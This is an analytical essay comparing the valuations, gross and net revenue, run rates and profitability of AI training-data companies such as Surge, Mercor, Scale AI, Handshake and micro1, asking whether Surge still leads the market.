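Dividing valuation by revenue in each row can mislead because the two figures may come from different dates. Micro1's valuation works out to half a year's revenue, but its investors paid that price in September 2025. Sacra puts its run rate at $125 million at the end of that year, so they paid at least four times the run rate if micro1 was growing at the time. Its billings have since grown about eightfold, and no newer valuation is public. The revenue figure is also uncertain. Contrary Research puts micro1 at $500 million in August 2026, so Sacra's more recent estimate would require it to have doubled in two months.

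Handshake's $3.5 billion valuation dates from January 2022, three years before it sold any human data. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology employers, lists an estimate of $2.5 billion for May 2026, based on the resale market for existing shares. A 29% drop seems implausible for a company that added a business with nearly $1 billion in billings over that period. The estimate may reflect only a few trades. Augment's *Handshake*, a page on a marketplace for such shares, lists trading in them as not open.

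Two estimates of what Handshake keeps a year, $300 million and $450 million, differ because the first covers only AI training and the second covers the whole company. Augment's summary of an April 2026 report gives about $300 million from AI training after contractors' pay, plus about $150 million from recruiting. Sacra's *Handshake* gives the combined $450 million.

Handshake's growth since then is less clear. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that gross annualized revenue from AI training was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Lord gave about the same figure at the end of August, though he also said $2 billion was in sight. Either growth slowed sharply over the summer or he was repeating a round number.

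Snorkel is easier to compare, because its valuation and run rate date from the same week. Investors valued it at about nine times its run rate. At that multiple, Surge would have needed a run rate of $3.2 billion to justify the $30 billion valuation under discussion in 2025. However, investors were paying more for this kind of revenue in 2025. Mercor sold shares at a $10 billion valuation that October. Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* gives its run rate as $500 million in August, and Sacra's *Mercor* gives $760 million for the end of the year. Its October run rate was between the two, so its valuation was 13 to 20 times its run rate, not far below the 20 to 25 times revenue in the September figures for Surge.

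### Mercor's $2 billion and its $361 million

Foody wrote in July 2026 that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that give a much smaller figure, $614 million in gross revenue for the first half of 2026, which was 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies about $361 million for 2025, less than a third of what Surge reportedly took in in 2024.

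Mercor's two numbers can both be right. A $2 billion run rate means billings of about $167 million in one month. If Mercor's run rate had risen steadily from $760 million at the start of January to $2 billion at the end of June, it would have billed about $690 million over the half-year. The actual total was somewhat lower, so more of the growth must have come late in the period.

One possible reason is a data breach in March, after which Meta, then a large customer, paused all its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* says the attack exposed up to four terabytes of data. Mercor called the impact "very limited", and its run rate kept rising without Meta's work.

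Mercor's run rate at the end of 2025 was 63% of Surge's 2024 revenue, but its revenue for the whole of 2025 was only 30% of Surge's 2024 figure. Using the run rate therefore makes Mercor look about twice as large relative to Surge as using its annual revenue does.

By November 2026 Foody was reporting gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, or a run rate of $3 billion a year. If monthly billings rose evenly between June and October and then stayed flat, Mercor will take in about $2 billion in 2026. On that path it would have passed $1.2 billion for the year around the end of September.

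### What Mercor keeps, and what Surge might

When Foody announced Mercor's $750 million round at a $20 billion valuation on 10 November 2026, he wrote that it included a tender, in which employees sell some of their shares. Riley notes that Mercor named no lead investor and did not disclose how much of the money went to employees. Surge had planned a similar mix of new and existing shares in 2025, but unlike Surge, Mercor completed its sale.

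The Next Web reports that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, so Mercor would keep $600 million to $800 million of a $2 billion gross run rate. Its $20 billion valuation is therefore 10 times the gross rate but 25 to 33 times the net rate. With the newer $3 billion gross rate, the valuation is about 7 times gross and 17 to 22 times net.

Mercor was already discussing the $20 billion valuation in July, when its revenue run rate was $2 billion. The run rate had grown by half by the time the round was announced, but the valuation had not changed. Investors may have agreed on the valuation months earlier, or they may have been less willing to pay for growth by autumn.

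Sacra says companies in this business generally report revenue before paying contractors, which suggests that Surge's $1.2 billion is gross. If it is, and if Surge's contractors receive the same share as Mercor's, Surge kept $360 million to $480 million in 2024. Forbes's $24 billion estimate of Surge's value would then be 50 to 67 times net revenue.

The assumption about the contractors' share is less certain, mainly because Surge charges more than its rivals. Suppose Mercor bills $100 for an hour of work and pays the expert $65. If Surge billed $150 for the same hour at the same pay, it would keep $85, or 57%. Its net revenue would then be about $680 million, and a $24 billion valuation would be 35 times that. The 50% premium is the bottom of Contrary Research's range. But a higher price doesn't widen the margin if Surge has to pay experts proportionally more to get better work.

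Surge's revenue multiple is twice Mercor's on Contrary Research's own numbers, although Contrary Research describes the two as comparable. Surge's $24 billion valuation is 20 times its $1.2 billion in revenue, while Mercor's $20 billion is 10 times its $2 billion. The comparison also uses Mercor's best month but a Surge total that was nine months old when Forbes made its estimate. If both companies are measured by their last full year of gross revenue, Mercor has the higher multiple, at 55 times its 2025 revenue. But Mercor is growing so fast that last year's revenue is a poor guide to what investors thought they were buying.

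### Why Scale's price is a special case

Meta's purchase valued Scale at $29 billion, or about 33 times its 2024 revenue of $870 million. Ordinary investors had valued Scale much lower, which weakens the case for using Meta's price to support a high one for Surge, even though Surge had more revenue. *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, expected annual recurring revenue of $1.4 billion by the end of that year. The $14 billion valuation, set by investors in May 2024, was ten times that forecast. Scale ended the year at a run rate of about $1.5 billion, and Meta's valuation was 19 times that.

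Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% stake in Scale AI, which would have cost about $6.9 billion at the 2024 price. Part of the $7.4 billion difference must reflect a year of growth. Meta can't have been paying for control in the usual sense, because the shares carry no votes, according to Contrary Research. But it did hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, through the deal, and large technology companies were paying billions for people at the time. Google, for example, paid $2.4 billion to hire the founders of Windsurf, an AI coding company, and license its technology, according to MarketScale.

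Scale's current size is unknown. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026) lists its annualized revenue at $1.5 billion in April 2026, the same figure as at the end of 2024, so this may be the old number. Contrary Research says that Microsoft and xAI also ended their contracts with Scale after the Meta deal. Scale told Forbes that its revenue has grown since Wang left.

### Does Surge still lead?

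Surge almost certainly took in more than Mercor in 2025. Surge's revenue would have had to fall 70% from its reported 2024 level to match Mercor's $361 million. Scale hasn't published its total, so it is unclear whether Surge also stayed ahead of Scale.

Mercor has probably overtaken Surge since 2024. Surge would need to have grown by two-thirds in two years to match Mercor's likely $2 billion for 2026. That growth would be modest in a market where micro1 and Snorkel have multiplied their revenue within a year, so Surge could still be level with Mercor for the year as a whole. Matching Mercor's latest monthly billings is harder, because Surge would have to be two and a half times its 2024 size, despite reportedly losing OpenAI, which kept buying from Mercor.

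Surge's silence is only weak evidence that it has fallen behind. Most companies that had doubled their revenue would say so, but Surge also said very little while it was growing fastest. Handshake and micro1, at about $1 billion each, are close to Surge's reported 2024 revenue, so they have caught up only if Surge's revenue has since stayed flat or fallen.

Surge and Mercor could be closer in net revenue. At its current run rate, Mercor keeps $900 million to $1.2 billion a year after paying contractors. If Surge's higher prices let it keep 57% of its billings, as in the example above, it would need gross revenue of $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion to match that.

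When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it cited GDP.pdf, a public Surge benchmark that tests how well models read complex documents. Anthropic cited the same benchmark and a Surge mathematics benchmark that month. Contrary Research treats these citations as the clearest outside evidence of Surge's standing. They are evidence of its reputation, but not of sales, because a lab can use a public benchmark without buying anything. OpenAI had reportedly stopped being a customer.

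A large pool of contractors is less of an advantage in selling reinforcement learning environments. Contrary Research notes that these are software products, so Surge's strength in ratings won't necessarily transfer to them. Prime Intellect, which builds environments and never ran a labelling business, reported more than $100 million in annualized revenue in July 2026. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications to train agents.

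### Does rank matter if Surge is profitable?

Chen could reasonably reply that the ranking matters little, because Surge doesn't need to impress investors with a run rate and can turn down work that pays badly. Chen also kept a far larger share of Surge than Mercor's three founders kept of their company. Forbes estimates that Chen owns about 75% of Surge, a stake worth $18 billion at the magazine's own valuation, and that Mercor's founders each own 21%, a stake worth $4.2 billion at a price investors have paid.

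Surge has probably also made more profit than Mercor. If it paid contractors the same share of revenue as Mercor and spent $100 million on staff, it would have had $260 million to $380 million left in 2024 before software, legal costs and tax. Sacra reports that Mercor made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025. Even if the Surge estimate is several times too high, it would still be well ahead of Mercor's profit for that period.

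It is less clear that this advantage has lasted. Sacra says Mercor was generating cash by early 2026, and its net revenue and costs have both grown a great deal since. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the computing needed to run AI models, as on employees' salaries. If 400 staff earned an average of $300,000, an illustrative figure, salaries and inference would together cost $480 million a year, or 40% to 53% of what Mercor now keeps after paying contractors.

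Micro1 has also grown on little money. It had raised $41.6 million by August 2026, when its run rate was $500 million. Contrary Research considers this the best evidence that others can copy the business cheaply, and calls it the hardest part of Surge's position to defend.

Outside money also offers protection that past profits may not. Mercor lost Meta's work and still raised $750 million eight months later. Its customer base has more than doubled to over 100, although AI model makers still supplied 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Surge depends on about a dozen labs and has no investors to ask for money if one leaves. It may have built up enough cash not to need them, but it has never published a balance sheet.

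Several years of profit may well matter more to Chen and his staff than first place. An outside investor would care more about growth, and Surge's rivals have published much better evidence of their growth than Surge has.
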